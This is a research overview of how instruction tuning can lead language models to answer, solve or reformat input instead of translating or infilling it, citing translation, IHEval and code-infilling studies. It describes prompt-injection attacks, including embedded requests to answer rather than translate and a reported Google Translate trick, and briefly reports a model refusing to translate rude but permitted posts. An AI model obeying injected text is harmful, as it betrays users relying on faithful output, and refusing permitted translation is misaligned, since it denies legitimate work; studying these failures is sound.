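# How instruction tuning can make a language model ignore the task it is given

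## Instruction tuning and two ways it can displace the requested task

Instruction tuning is a stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chat assistants. Developers take a model that has learned only to predict text and train it further on many instructions, each paired with a good response, until it does what users ask. This training can also make the model do what it practised instead of the task it is given. A tuned model asked to translate a question may answer it instead, and a model tuned on one narrow kind of output may produce that kind of output even when the user asks for something else.

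### How a base model takes on a task

A base model is a language model before any instruction tuning. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It treats a command like any other text, continuing it with whatever tends to follow text of that sort. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the usual example: a base model that receives a question may continue with related questions, as an exam sheet would. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) asked LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, to translate "The dog runs." into French. The model continued in English: "The dog runs after the cat".

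To get a base model to do a task, people therefore write the prompt as a document whose natural continuation is the answer. The most reliable way is to include worked examples. A prompt for correcting grammar might contain three pairs of lines, each with a sentence labelled as poor English and its correction labelled as good English, followed by a fourth poor sentence with the good version left blank. A prompt with no examples is zero-shot, a prompt with one is one-shot, and a prompt with several is few-shot. The examples affect the model only while they are in the prompt. Researchers call this effect in-context learning, though Hanada points out that "learning" is an odd word for it, since the model's parameters don't change.

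The examples can matter a lot. On English-to-French translation, LaMDA-PT scored 11.2 BLEU with no examples and 31.5 with five. (BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference, on a scale from 0 to 100.) The model evidently already had the ability to translate, but the zero-shot prompt mostly didn't elicit it.

### What instruction tuning optimizes

Instruction tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that fix its probabilities, so the effect persists from one prompt to the next. The training data are pairs of a prompt $P_i$ and a response $R_i$. The prompt consists of an instruction and, in many cases, an input for the instruction to act on. Training lowers the following loss:

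$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{|R_i|} \log p_\theta\left(r_{i,t} \mid P_i,\, r_{i,1}, \dots, r_{i,t-1}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $r_{i,t}$ for the $t$-th token of the response. The loss is the negative log-probability of the response tokens, given the instruction, the input and the preceding response tokens. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6. Each training step shifts the weights a little to make the training responses more probable.

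The inner sum includes only response tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes this conventional loss as one of many possible settings, with a weight of 0 on prompt tokens and 1 on response tokens. The prompt still affects the loss because the probability of every response token depends on it, but the loss doesn't measure how well the model predicts the prompt.

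$P_i$ is a single string of tokens, and no term in the loss marks which part is the instruction and which part is the material to work on. The people who built the dataset know that "Translate into German" is a command and that the sentence after it is the text to translate, but the model can lower the loss by learning any rule that makes the training responses probable. Suppose that nearly every question in the tuning data is paired with its answer. The rules "follow the prompt's overall instruction" and "when there is a question, answer it" then predict almost the same responses, so their losses are nearly the same. Only examples on which the two rules disagree can separate them, such as instructions to translate a question, proofread it or count its words. The people who assemble the data decide how many such examples to include.

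The finished model, like the training loss, has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* states that inside a language model there is no distinction between the two, only a next token. A tuned model may well have learned to treat instructions and data differently, but only as a statistical regularity, which can fail on unusual prompts.

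### The original test: FLAN

Because the loss does not treat commands differently from other text, tuning might teach a model little beyond the tasks it practises. Wei and colleagues tested whether it teaches more. They gathered 62 existing language datasets, sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task (translation, sentiment analysis, reading comprehension and so on), and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a film review instead of classifying one. They tuned LaMDA-PT on the mixture, using at most 30,000 examples from each dataset, and called the result FLAN. The tuning took fewer than 2 percent as many steps as the original training.

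To measure performance on unfamiliar tasks, Wei and colleagues tuned a separate model for each task cluster, leaving that cluster out of training and using it for testing. Google Research's *Introducing FLAN* explains that leaving out a single dataset would have been too lenient, because practice on one question-answering dataset may help with another. The model tested on translation had therefore seen no translation tasks during tuning. The table gives the BLEU scores that Wei and colleagues report for this model and for the base model.

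| Direction | Base model, no examples | Base model, five examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
| French to English | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| English to German | 7.7 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| German to English | 20.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| Romanian to English | 9.7 | 37.5 | 36.8 |

FLAN's gains over the base model are very large when the base model gets no examples, but they mostly disappear when it gets five, with FLAN ahead in three translation directions and behind in three. This suggests that tuning on other tasks taught the model to use an instruction as a cue for what to do, and that its ability to translate came from the original training. The base model could do almost nothing with plain instructions, so the team gave it prompts written for GPT-3, an OpenAI base model. Each model thus had the kind of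 prompt that suited it. Across all task types, with neither model given examples, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when the team chose the best template on development data.

The gains depended on model size. In a further experiment, the team tuned models of 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on seven task clusters and tested them on three others. The two largest models improved on the held-out tasks, while those with 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse. Wei and colleagues guess, and say they are guessing, that learning some forty tasks used up the small models' capacity and left none for new ones. Average scores cannot confirm this, because a small model that carried a practised habit over to the new tasks would show the same drop. The 8-billion threshold is also not general, since the same paper cites work in which BART, with 140 million parameters,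 improved on unseen tasks after tuning on instructions combined with examples.

Two of their side experiments bear on what tuning teaches. In one, the team removed the instructions from the training data, so that the model saw only inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court." A model trained this way has to infer the task from the text itself. When the team then tested it with ordinary instructions, it averaged 15.0 BLEU on held-out translation, against 30.7 for FLAN, and scored 25.5 on held-out factual questions, against 56.6. Tuning on many tasks is evidently not enough; the model has to be trained on data in which the instruction determines the output. In the other experiment, adding datasets within each cluster raised held-out scores by almost 10 percent on average, while adding differently worded templates for the same datasets had almost no effect.

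FLAN's results are good evidence that instruction tuning can teach a model useful behavior that extends well beyond the training tasks. But instructions add little to tasks phrased as sentences to complete, and FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks.

### Two failures on one prompt

The requested task is the one that the prompt as a whole specifies. For the prompt "Translate into German: What is the capital of France?", that task is translation, and the right output is the German question "Was ist die Hauptstadt von Frankreich?"

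A model that outputs "Paris" has replaced the task by answering the embedded question as though the user had asked it directly. In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) tested models on this kind of prompt and found that some outputs answered the question instead of translating it. They count any answer as a failed translation, in either language, correct or not. A clumsy German translation of the question counts as a success because the model attempted the right task.

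Suppose a model tuned on thousands of statements to be marked true or false responds to the same prompt with "True". This output does not even fit the embedded question. The model has applied its training format to a prompt that doesn't call for it. Researchers call this format specialization, and training experiments have measured how quickly it develops.

Replacing the question with a statement, such as "The train leaves at noon," distinguishes the two problems. A model that answers questions instead of translating them should translate this sentence correctly, because there is nothing to answer. The format-specialized model will still output "True". The cause would be harder to identify if the tuning data were all trivia questions with one-word answers. "Paris" would then both answer the question instead of translating it and match the training format, so it would take several different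 prompts to determine which habit produced it.

An instruction-tuned model can also do another task when it is asked to answer a question. Among FLAN's failures, Wei and colleagues include a prompt that asked the model to answer a question in Danish. The model translated the question into Danish instead. This single hand-picked example can't show how often such failures happen, but it suggests that answering is not the only behavior that can replace the requested task.

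### Overfitting, forgetting and injection

A model can fail in either way without overfitting in the strict sense, though writers on this subject often call both failures "overfitting". A model overfits when it matches its training data at the expense of new data of the same kind, so its loss rises on held-out examples from the same source. If the tuning data consist of ordinary questions and answers, a model that answers every question in its input may still do very well on held-out examples.

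Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, found this separation in reasoning tasks. They fine-tuned a Llama model on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, with jacks, queens and kings all counting as 10. Then they tested it with those cards worth 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy under the changed rules peaked early in training and then fell, while the loss on unseen hands under the original rules kept improving. Jin and colleagues state that this is not overfitting. They saw a similar pattern when they tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematical reasoning. From the point where the model performed best outside mathematics to the end of training, its average on the mathematics tests rose from 59.7 to 62.5, while its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 61.4 to 52.1.

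Such drops in performance are usually called catastrophic forgetting, which means doing worse on earlier tasks after training on new ones. The term suggests that the model has lost the skill, but a lower score alone does not show this. A model that outputs "Paris" may still be able to translate the sentence but have done the wrong task, in which case a clearer prompt or a single example might bring the translation back. Telling a lost skill from an unused one takes further tests.

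Prompt injection is a different problem, in which the material contains an instruction, typically planted, that competes with the user's. Sun and Miceli-Barone tested models with and without such an instruction. Their plain prompts contained only a question to translate, and their attack prompts put a sentence before the same question telling the model to answer it instead of translating it. A model that follows the added sentence has obeyed the wrong instruction, while one that answers the plain question has mistaken material for a request. Both errors plausibly arise because the model does not reliably separate instructions from material. But results on attacks cannot substitute for results on innocent text, which is this report's main concern.

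### Is the tuning to blame?

To show that instruction tuning caused a chat model to answer "Paris", the evidence has to rule out that base models fail in the same way. Base models do fail. LaMDA-PT drifted into text about a cat, and when Sun and Miceli-Barone asked Llama 2, a base model from Meta, to translate out of English with no examples, it tended to repeat the English question. But these failures are different, because neither model answered anything, and one example was enough to get Llama 2 translating well.

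Still, language models answered questions before instruction tuning was introduced. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model without instruction tuning, completed factual questions with answers. Hanada notes that only about 4 percent of its answers on a full test set were right, but even the wrong ones tended to be of the right kind, such as a person's name for a "who" question or a state for a question about states. Text on the web contains many questions followed by answers, and a base model could in principle respond "Paris" to the translation prompt for that reason alone. Tuning would then have strengthened an existing tendency or left it unchanged.

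A fair comparison therefore needs to test the same model before and after tuning, on the same sentences, with a prompt that gives the base model a reasonable chance of translating. It also needs a record of the wrong outputs, because a repeated question, an answer and the word "True" can all get the same low score but point to different causes.

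## Translation tests in which models answer the question instead

Translation exposes this failure well because a correct translation of a question is itself a question, so a tester can often spot an answer without knowing the target language. Sun and Miceli-Barone built their test around this, using as text to translate the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, an English collection for checking whether language models answer truthfully. To test translation into English as well, they produced German, French, Romanian and Russian versions with mBART-50, which had no tendency to answer questions because it was fine-tuned only for translation. They then checked its output by hand and removed bad or incomplete translations.

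The six model families form three pairs, each consisting of a family and its instruction-tuned version: T5 and FLAN-T5 from Google, GPT-3 and InstructGPT from OpenAI, and Llama 2 and Llama2-chat from Meta. The models range from 61 million parameters for the smallest T5 to 175 billion for the largest GPT-3. Because time and money were limited, the tests differed between families. The T5 and FLAN-T5 models translated only out of English and had no worked examples. The OpenAI models always had one example, and the Llama models were tested both with and without one.

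### Counting question marks

BLEU was the wrong measure for this experiment because it gives extra credit for unbroken runs of words that match the reference translation, and an answer to the question can contain such runs. One of the reference questions asks which movies are "still banned in Australia for being offensive". A good translation that used "films" instead of "movies" and "offensiveness" instead of "being offensive" scored 23. An output that answered the question by stating that no movies are banned in Australia for being offensive scored 39. The answer kept a run of six words from the reference, while the good translation broke that run near its end. This problem is unlikely to be rare, since people and models often answer a question by repeating most of its wording.

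Sun and Miceli-Barone measured the share of outputs that ended in a question mark, as every reference translation did. They call this "question mark accuracy" and treat any other ending as a sign that the model answered the question or wrote something irrelevant.

A missing question mark doesn't prove that the model answered the question, because it may have produced unrelated text or a translation with the wrong punctuation. A question in the wrong language also counts as correct. Sun and Miceli-Barone checked a selection of outputs by hand and acknowledge that some failed translations may still end in a question mark. An accuracy of 0.73 means that 27 percent of outputs lacked a question mark, but the share of actual answers could be lower or higher.

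### Plain questions and the effect of English

The table gives the average accuracy on plain questions, with no competing instruction in the text.

| Other language | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.904 | 0.731 |
| French | 0.926 | 0.739 |
| Romanian | 0.908 | 0.746 |
| Russian | 0.903 | 0.708 |

About nine in ten outputs ended in a question mark when the question was in another language, compared with about seven in ten when it was in English.

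Average accuracy was much lower on the attack prompts, which told the model to answer instead of translating. It fell to 0.629 for German to English and 0.486 for English to German, and to 0.734 for French to English and 0.545 for English to French. The gap between the two directions is present with or without the attack.

Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that an English question is a stronger distraction because the models are best at English. Their training text was mostly English, and the instruction data for the tuned models probably was too. If this is right, more training data in a language makes it harder for a model to treat a question in that language as text to translate.

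The T5 and FLAN-T5 models translated only out of English, which complicates the averages. The German row, for example, compares six families in one direction with four in the other. Only the Russian row compares the same four families, the OpenAI and Llama ones, in both directions. The Russian gap is the widest of the four gaps, at 0.195, so the T5 models do not produce the effect. Copying probably hides part of the effect, since each English question that the Llama 2 base models returned untranslated counted as a success.

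The explanation is less certain than the gap. Most of these models write better English than German or Russian, so translating out of English is also harder for them, and they may make more errors in that direction for reasons unrelated to any tendency to answer the question. Deciding between the two explanations would require counting actual answers in each direction, because checking for a final question mark doesn't distinguish answers from other errors.

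### What these results imply about tuning

The averages combine base and tuned models, so they alone are not evidence that instruction tuning causes the failure. The pairs of families are more informative.

Instruction tuning seems to have helped Llama 2 when the prompt contained no example and hurt it when the prompt contained one. Without an example, the base model scored below 10 BLEU on translation from English because it copied the source text, while Llama2-chat did translate, and larger versions translated better. With one example, the base model's accuracy was almost perfect, while Llama2-chat did worse than it had without one. Sun and Miceli-Barone guess that instruction tuning interferes with the ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

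A weakness in learning from examples could plausibly explain why Llama2-chat answered the questions instead of translating them, but the layout of the prompts may have contributed as much. The translation instruction was in the system message, the part of a chat prompt where a developer sets the model's task. The worked example then appeared as an earlier exchange between a user and the assistant, and the test question came as the user's next message. Chat models are trained on many conversations in which the user's next message is a question that needs an answer, and this format may have prompted one here.

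The OpenAI results further complicate the case against tuning. On plain questions, both GPT-3 and InstructGPT generally improved with size. On attacked questions, their accuracy from English into German and French peaked at the second or third of the four sizes and then dropped sharply. Asked to translate an attacked question about why veins look blue, the InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters returned questions in German. The 175-billion-parameter version wrote better German, but it explained the color of veins instead of translating the question.

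Two later models of the same size, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, translated the whole text, including the sentence that told them not to. Sun and Miceli-Barone attribute this to training on computer code, instruction tuning or both. If instruction tuning is part of the reason, it can also make a model better at sticking to translation. The experiment shows that language models sometimes answer what they should translate and that the direction of translation matters a lot, but the evidence that tuning is to blame is mixed.

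### Translation systems in a 2024 competition

Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, ran the TruthfulQA questions through the systems in that year's general translation task at WMT, an annual machine translation competition. To tell answers from other failures, they supplemented the question-mark count by having GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, sort every output into translation, answer or other.

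The comparison covered four types of system. The first was general-purpose language models, such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, which received four example translations in each prompt. The second was language models that teams had fine-tuned for translation. The third was systems with other designs, including encoder-decoder networks, in which one part encodes the source text and another generates the translation. The fourth was commercial online translators, whose names the organizers withheld. The table gives averages over all language pairs, first for plain questions and then for questions that follow a direct instruction not to translate.

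| Type of system | Answers, plain | Final question mark, plain | Answers, attack | Final question mark, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Language models fine-tuned for translation | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Other designs | 0.06 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Online translators | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.94 |

Most of the "answers" in the first column are probably mistakes by the judge. Practically all outputs of the online translators ended in a question mark, yet GPT-4o mini labeled 7 percent of them as answers. It would also be odd for such different systems to answer plain questions at the same rate, about one in sixteen.

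The results for single language pairs support this reading. The judge labeled 0 to 0.2 percent of the general-purpose models' outputs as answers when they translated from English into German, but 2.4 to 5.1 percent when they translated from English into Russian. For one online translator, the rate rose from 0 percent in German to 4.2 percent in Russian. Yet 99.8 percent of its Russian outputs ended in a question mark, so at least 4 percent must have ended in one and still been labeled as answers. Miceli-Barone and Sun acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes and that they had no human evaluation to check it against.

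For five of the six general-purpose models with results in both languages, fewer than 1 percent of outputs in each language lacked the question mark, so these five models almost never answered a plain question on these two language pairs. The result is reassuring, but each prompt contained four translations to imitate, and the same models might have done worse with only an instruction.

Under attack, the general-purpose models started answering questions instead of translating them. Two different measures show this: the judge's figure rose from 0.06 to 0.46, and the share of outputs ending in a question mark fell from 0.98 to 0.62. These are averages across models that differed widely. When translating from English into German, Claude 3 answered 97 percent of the questions, Command R+ 45 percent, GPT-4 20 percent and NVIDIA's NeMo 0.5 percent. The rate also depended on the target language.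 Llama 3 answered 14 percent of the questions it should have translated into German and 87 percent of those it should have translated into Russian.

For the models fine-tuned for translation, the rise in the share of outputs counted as answers, from 0.06 to 0.26, is harder to trust. The share ending in a question mark barely fell, from 0.98 to 0.95, so at least 21 percent of outputs both ended in a question mark and counted as answers. Some of the rise is probably real, because the share of outputs that resembled the reference translation more closely than the reference answers also fell, from 0.93 to 0.74. These models kept to translation more often than the general-purpose ones did, and Miceli-Barone and Sun suggest that fine-tuning on translation makes them less likely to perform other tasks. The comparison can't confirm this, because the two groups consist of different models.

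The judge's figures are least useful for the more elaborate attacks. In one attack, the text to be translated includes a worked example of question answering, so even a faithful translation contains an answer. One online translator translated this text from English into Russian very well, with a BLEU score of 82.9 and a question mark at the end of nearly every output. The judge, GPT-4o mini, still classified 78 percent of those outputs as answers.

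In this test, English was not always the more distracting language. For Czech to Ukrainian and Japanese to Chinese, Miceli-Barone and Sun tried attacks in the proper source language and in English. Under the direct instruction, the general-purpose models' share of answers was 0.23 lower when the text was in English, and their question-mark accuracy was 0.31 higher. For online translators and fine-tuned models, the judge classified more outputs as answers when the text was in English, but their question-mark accuracy barely changed. However, English is unusual input for a system set to translate from Japanese, and the plain questions were never tested with this mismatch, so the earlier finding on plain text still stands.

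### Math problems as text to translate

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used math problems instead of factual questions in *IHEval*, a set of tests of whether models give a developer's instructions priority over a user's. They asked 13 instruction-tuned models to translate word problems from English into Spanish. They note that such cases arise in practice when people use a language model to translate instruction data and need the instructions translated, not answered.

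The models received each problem in three settings. In the single-message setting, one user message contained both the instruction and the problem, with labels marking the English text and the place for the Spanish. In the plain setting, the system message told the model to translate whatever the user wrote, and the user's message contained only the problem. In the conflict setting, the user's message also asked the model to solve the problem, so the correct output was a Spanish translation of the whole message, including that request. Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how much the output's wording overlaps with a human translation.

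| Model | Single message | Plain | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7 | 80.3 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.4 | 72.0 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.0 | 73.9 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77.3 | 74.7 | 23.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 76.9 | 79.8 | 29.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.5 | 57.2 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.9 | 64.4 | 24.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5 | 48.9 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.0 | 59.5 | 15.2 |
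| Mistral 7B | 61.1 | 39.1 | 15.2 |
| Mistral Large | 78.5 | 78.3 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.7 | 64.4 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2 72B | 75.0 | 75.3 | 58.4 |

The plain column matters most because nothing in the user's message asks for a solution. All the Llama models lost at least 10 points when the problem moved into its own message, and Llama 3.1 8B lost almost 24. The same models translated the same problems well in the single-message setting, so they could still translate them. In the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the larger model lost less than the smaller one, and Mistral Large and Qwen2 72B lost practically nothing.

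The weaker models may have been solving the problems instead of translating them. Zhang and colleagues' scores are consistent with this but don't prove it, because they published a breakdown of errors only for the conflict setting. The instructions also differed somewhat, since the single-message prompt included an instruction to output only the translation and one version of the system message did not. Some models may have lost points for added remarks, although the scoring partly allowed for an extra line at the start or end.

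In the conflict setting, about four in five of the faulty outputs from six of the models contained a solution to the problem. The model solved the problem in English in 39.1 percent of the faulty outputs, solved it in Spanish in 19.8 percent, and translated it before solving it in 22 percent. In another 17.2 percent, it translated the problem but left out the request to solve it, which is a much milder fault, and in 1.7 percent it refused. When the model solved the problem in Spanish, it kept the target language from the developer's instruction but dropped the translation task.

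The wording of the prompt strongly affected the scores. When the system message told the models to translate everything, including any instructions, the average score against a mild request for a solution rose from 28.3 to 50.6. When the user's request was the stricter of the two, the average fell to 10.4. Developers can therefore partly work around this weakness, but a single score does not show how well a model would do with different wording.

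### Google Translate in February 2026

Outside the laboratory, Google Translate has also answered questions it was given to translate. Google moved the service to its Gemini models in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*. Users began posting screenshots of the answers in early February 2026. A typical input was a question in Chinese, followed on a new line by a request in English to include the answer in the translation. The output gave the question in English and then a short answer in parentheses.

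*Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt on 7 February to reproduce examples of Google Translate answering questions instead of translating them. All but one of the examples worked in a desktop browser. The system answered a question about whether it was conscious in about half of the attempts, and it answered simple questions about arithmetic and capital cities correctly. The trick, which adds a request to the question, worked from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French into English, but not from English into other languages. It also failed when the request was in another language or on the same line as the question, and when the author reworded it.

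Other people had less success. One commenter on the post failed on 10 February, whether they chose the source language or let the service detect it. Another failed on an Android phone. A third succeeded in a desktop browser, but when the browser identified itself as a phone, the output contained only the added request. These reports are consistent with the author's caution that Google may run different models for different users and may change them at any time. The 50 percent figure therefore describes one person's session rather than the service's overall failure rate.

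Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (9 February 2026) reports that the behavior appeared only in the newer Advanced mode and that switching to Classic mode avoided it. Google had not commented publicly by then, and Phonandroid's *Google Traduction se met curieusement à discuter avec les utilisateurs* also reports no comment from the company. None of this coverage mentions a fix, so it is unclear how long the problem lasted.

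Phonandroid points out that Google Translate first translated the question, and answered it only because the user had asked for an answer. This is prompt injection, and the reports do not show Google Translate answering plain questions that someone only wanted translated.

They also don't show how Google had set up the system. The LessWrong post's title presents the behavior as a flaw in "task-specific fine-tuning", though the post's author concedes that Google may have done something else. A Gemini model with extra training on translation could behave this way, but so could an ordinary instruction-tuned Gemini model with a translation prompt, and outsiders can't tell which Google used. Only if it was the first would the episode show that fine-tuning for translation doesn't reliably suppress a model's tendency to answer questions and follow instructions in the text, since the second involves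 no such fine-tuning.

The system's replies about itself don't establish which model it uses. Some described it as a large language model made by Google, which is true of every candidate. The Decoder reports that others identified it as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but calls that identification unreliable. In the comments on LessWrong, one user got replies that gave its job as teacher, and at other times as translator. Another commenter suggested that the model was making up examples of what a reply to each question might look like, which seems right.

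### Evidence on newer models

The translation scores above come from models released in 2024 or earlier, all of which now have successors. There seem to be no published tests of models from 2025 or 2026 on plain questions. The scores may well overstate the problem for today's leading models, since the best models of 2024 had only small drops in the plain setting of IHEval. The online translators' good results from 2024 may also be out of date. At least one major service has since changed its underlying model, though it is unclear whether that service was in the test because the results are anonymous.

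*MDER-DR* (2026), a paper on question answering, includes the prompt the researchers used to translate pairs of questions and answers. One of the prompt's rules forbids answering the question, and the prompt then repeats the ban in capital letters. This is a small sign that people still expect the failure, but the prompt alone doesn't show whether, or how often, the model would have answered the questions without the warnings.

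A chat model's habit of refusing some requests can also get in the way of translation. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) tested models on social media posts, many of them rude. Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate some posts that it treated as offensive or harmful. When the researchers added guidelines that described the translation more exactly, including an instruction to keep the profanity, refusals rose to as much as 8 percent on two of the datasets.

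Tower-7B, a model built on Llama 2 for translation, did not refuse in this way, but its translations hardly changed, whatever guidelines the prompt contained. The researchers conclude that it tends to keep to its own style and ignore the instructions. Training for translation had apparently made it reliable at the task but largely unresponsive to how the user wanted it done.

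## Base models compared with their instruction-tuned versions

In translation, Llama2-chat beat its base model when the prompt contained no example and lost to it when the prompt contained one. Researchers have also compared base and tuned models on other tasks outside ordinary conversation, such as filling gaps in code, choosing at random and finding a sentence in a long document. Both models in each pair start from the same weights, so a difference between them must come from the tuning or from how the researchers prompted each one.

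Tuning usually combines several changes. A developer may fine-tune on written responses, train on human preferences, introduce a chat format and add data that nobody outside the company has seen. Comparing the base model with the final one measures the combined effect of these changes and can't show which of them lowered the score. As with translation, a lower score alone also doesn't show whether the tuned model had lost the skill or done a different task.

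### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with responses written by hired labelers, then trained a reward model to predict which of several outputs the labelers would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make InstructGPT produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The training data were over 96 percent English. In a breakdown of customer prompts, open-ended writing made up 45.6 percent, and translation had no category of its own.

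During reinforcement learning, the model fell below GPT-3 on several public tests, including two of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), one of choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) and one of French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", meaning that training a model to do what users want lowers its performance on other tasks.

They reduced the tax by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last step. The training then maximizes

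$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi(x)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The $\beta$ term penalizes the model for drifting away from $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, the model that came out of the first step. Since $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is itself a tuned model, this penalty can't restore anything that the first step had already damaged. The $\gamma$ term rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text well. According to Ouyang and colleagues, this addition greatly reduced the drops on the public tests, and labelers liked the outputs about as much as before.

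The drop in translation could mean that the model had lost some of its ability in French or that it replied to the French text instead of translating it. On its website, OpenAI describes the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2 percent of the compute and data of pretraining. Such light training also seems unlikely to have erased the ability to read French, but this argument rests only on the amount of training.

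Instruction tuning made GPT-3 better at doing the requested task on the kinds of prompts that customers wrote. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's in 85 percent of comparisons, and in 71 percent when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. When a task called for using only the information in the prompt, such as summarizing a text, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of its outputs, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. InstructGPT also missed the instruction altogether less often.

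The first step also overfit the model in the strict sense, since its loss on held-out demonstrations got worse after one pass through the data. The team still made 16 passes because the scores from the reward model and the labelers' ratings kept improving.

### Code that nobody asked for

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, compared the base and tuned versions of seven open code models, four from the Qwen2.5-Coder family and three from DeepSeek-Coder, on infilling and guided completion. In infilling, the model receives the code before and after a gap and must write only what belongs in between. Pretraining for code models includes this task, with special markers for the parts of the file, and the researchers gave both versions of each model these markers instead of a chat format. In guided completion, the model receives the start of a function, with a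 comment describing what it should do, and writes the rest.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved on one test of each kind. SAFIM has 17,720 gaps in four programming languages, and ClassEval-Completion has 396 unfinished Python methods.

| Model | Infilling, base | Infilling, tuned | Completion, base | Completion, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 39.6 | 40.2 | 37.9 | 48.7 |
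| Qwen 7B | 48.0 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 58.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 62.9 | 55.3 | 36.1 | 63.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 69.7 | 57.4 | 54.8 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 47.5 | 26.8 | 30.3 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 60.3 | 23.6 | 47.5 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek 33B | 64.3 | 11.0 | 56.6 | 60.4 |

After instruction tuning, six of the seven models did worse at infilling, and all seven did better at completion. This pattern makes sense because a comment describing a function is much more like an instruction than a gap between two blocks of code is. Larger size did not prevent the decline, and in both families the largest model's SAFIM score fell the most.

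Two other infilling tests are less informative. One removes single lines from Python classes, and all seven tuned models scored 0.4 to 7.6 points lower on it than their base versions. But it accepts only exact matches, so some answers marked wrong may be correct lines written differently. The other, HumanEval Infilling, produced the largest relative drop the paper highlights, 61 percent for the smallest DeepSeek model. However, the paper's problem-by-problem counts show the tuned version solving more problems than the base version, so this figure is best left out of the comparison.

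Two of the researchers sorted samples of 50 failed outputs by type of failure for each of two models on each test. On SAFIM, extra code accounted for 10 percent of the failures of the base DeepSeek 6.7B and 58 percent of those of the tuned version. The extra code was typically a continuation past the end of the gap or another function definition. As a rough estimate, obtained by multiplying these shares by the failure rates in the table, failures from extra code rose from about 4 percent of all attempts to about 44 percent, while failures from code that was simply wrong fell from about 36 percent to about 32 percent.

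These numbers are imprecise because they come from samples of 50, and some outputs with extra code may also have filled the gap wrongly. Still, they suggest that the tuned DeepSeek model could usually write the missing piece and failed because it also wrote extra code. An automatic count over all infilling outputs is consistent with this. The share with a new function or class definition rose from about 1 percent in the DeepSeek base models to between 13 and 17 percent in the tuned ones. For Qwen 7B on SAFIM, however, extra code made up 22 percent of the failures both before and after tuning.

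Chang and colleagues also tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model themselves, using two public sets of coding instructions with 75,000 and 110,000 examples, and tested it at 12 points during tuning. After training on 5 percent of the first set, the model solved 81.7 percent of the HumanEval coding instructions, the same as at the end, so it evidently needs little data to learn to follow instructions.

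The average infilling score over the three tests declined only slightly, from about 66 for the base model to 64.8 across the first-stage checkpoints and 64.6 across the second-stage ones. The SAFIM score varied between 37 and 51 across checkpoints, far more than the average declined, so the score of any single checkpoint is weak evidence.

In the completion results, the score on ClassEval rose from 35.9 to 59.3, but the score on BigCodeBench, which tests the use of software libraries, fell from 39.7 to 27.9. Qwen's own tuned version of the same base model improved on BigCodeBench, to 46.5. This is strong evidence that the loss in performance depends on the tuning data and methods, not on instruction tuning as such.

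### Choosing at random

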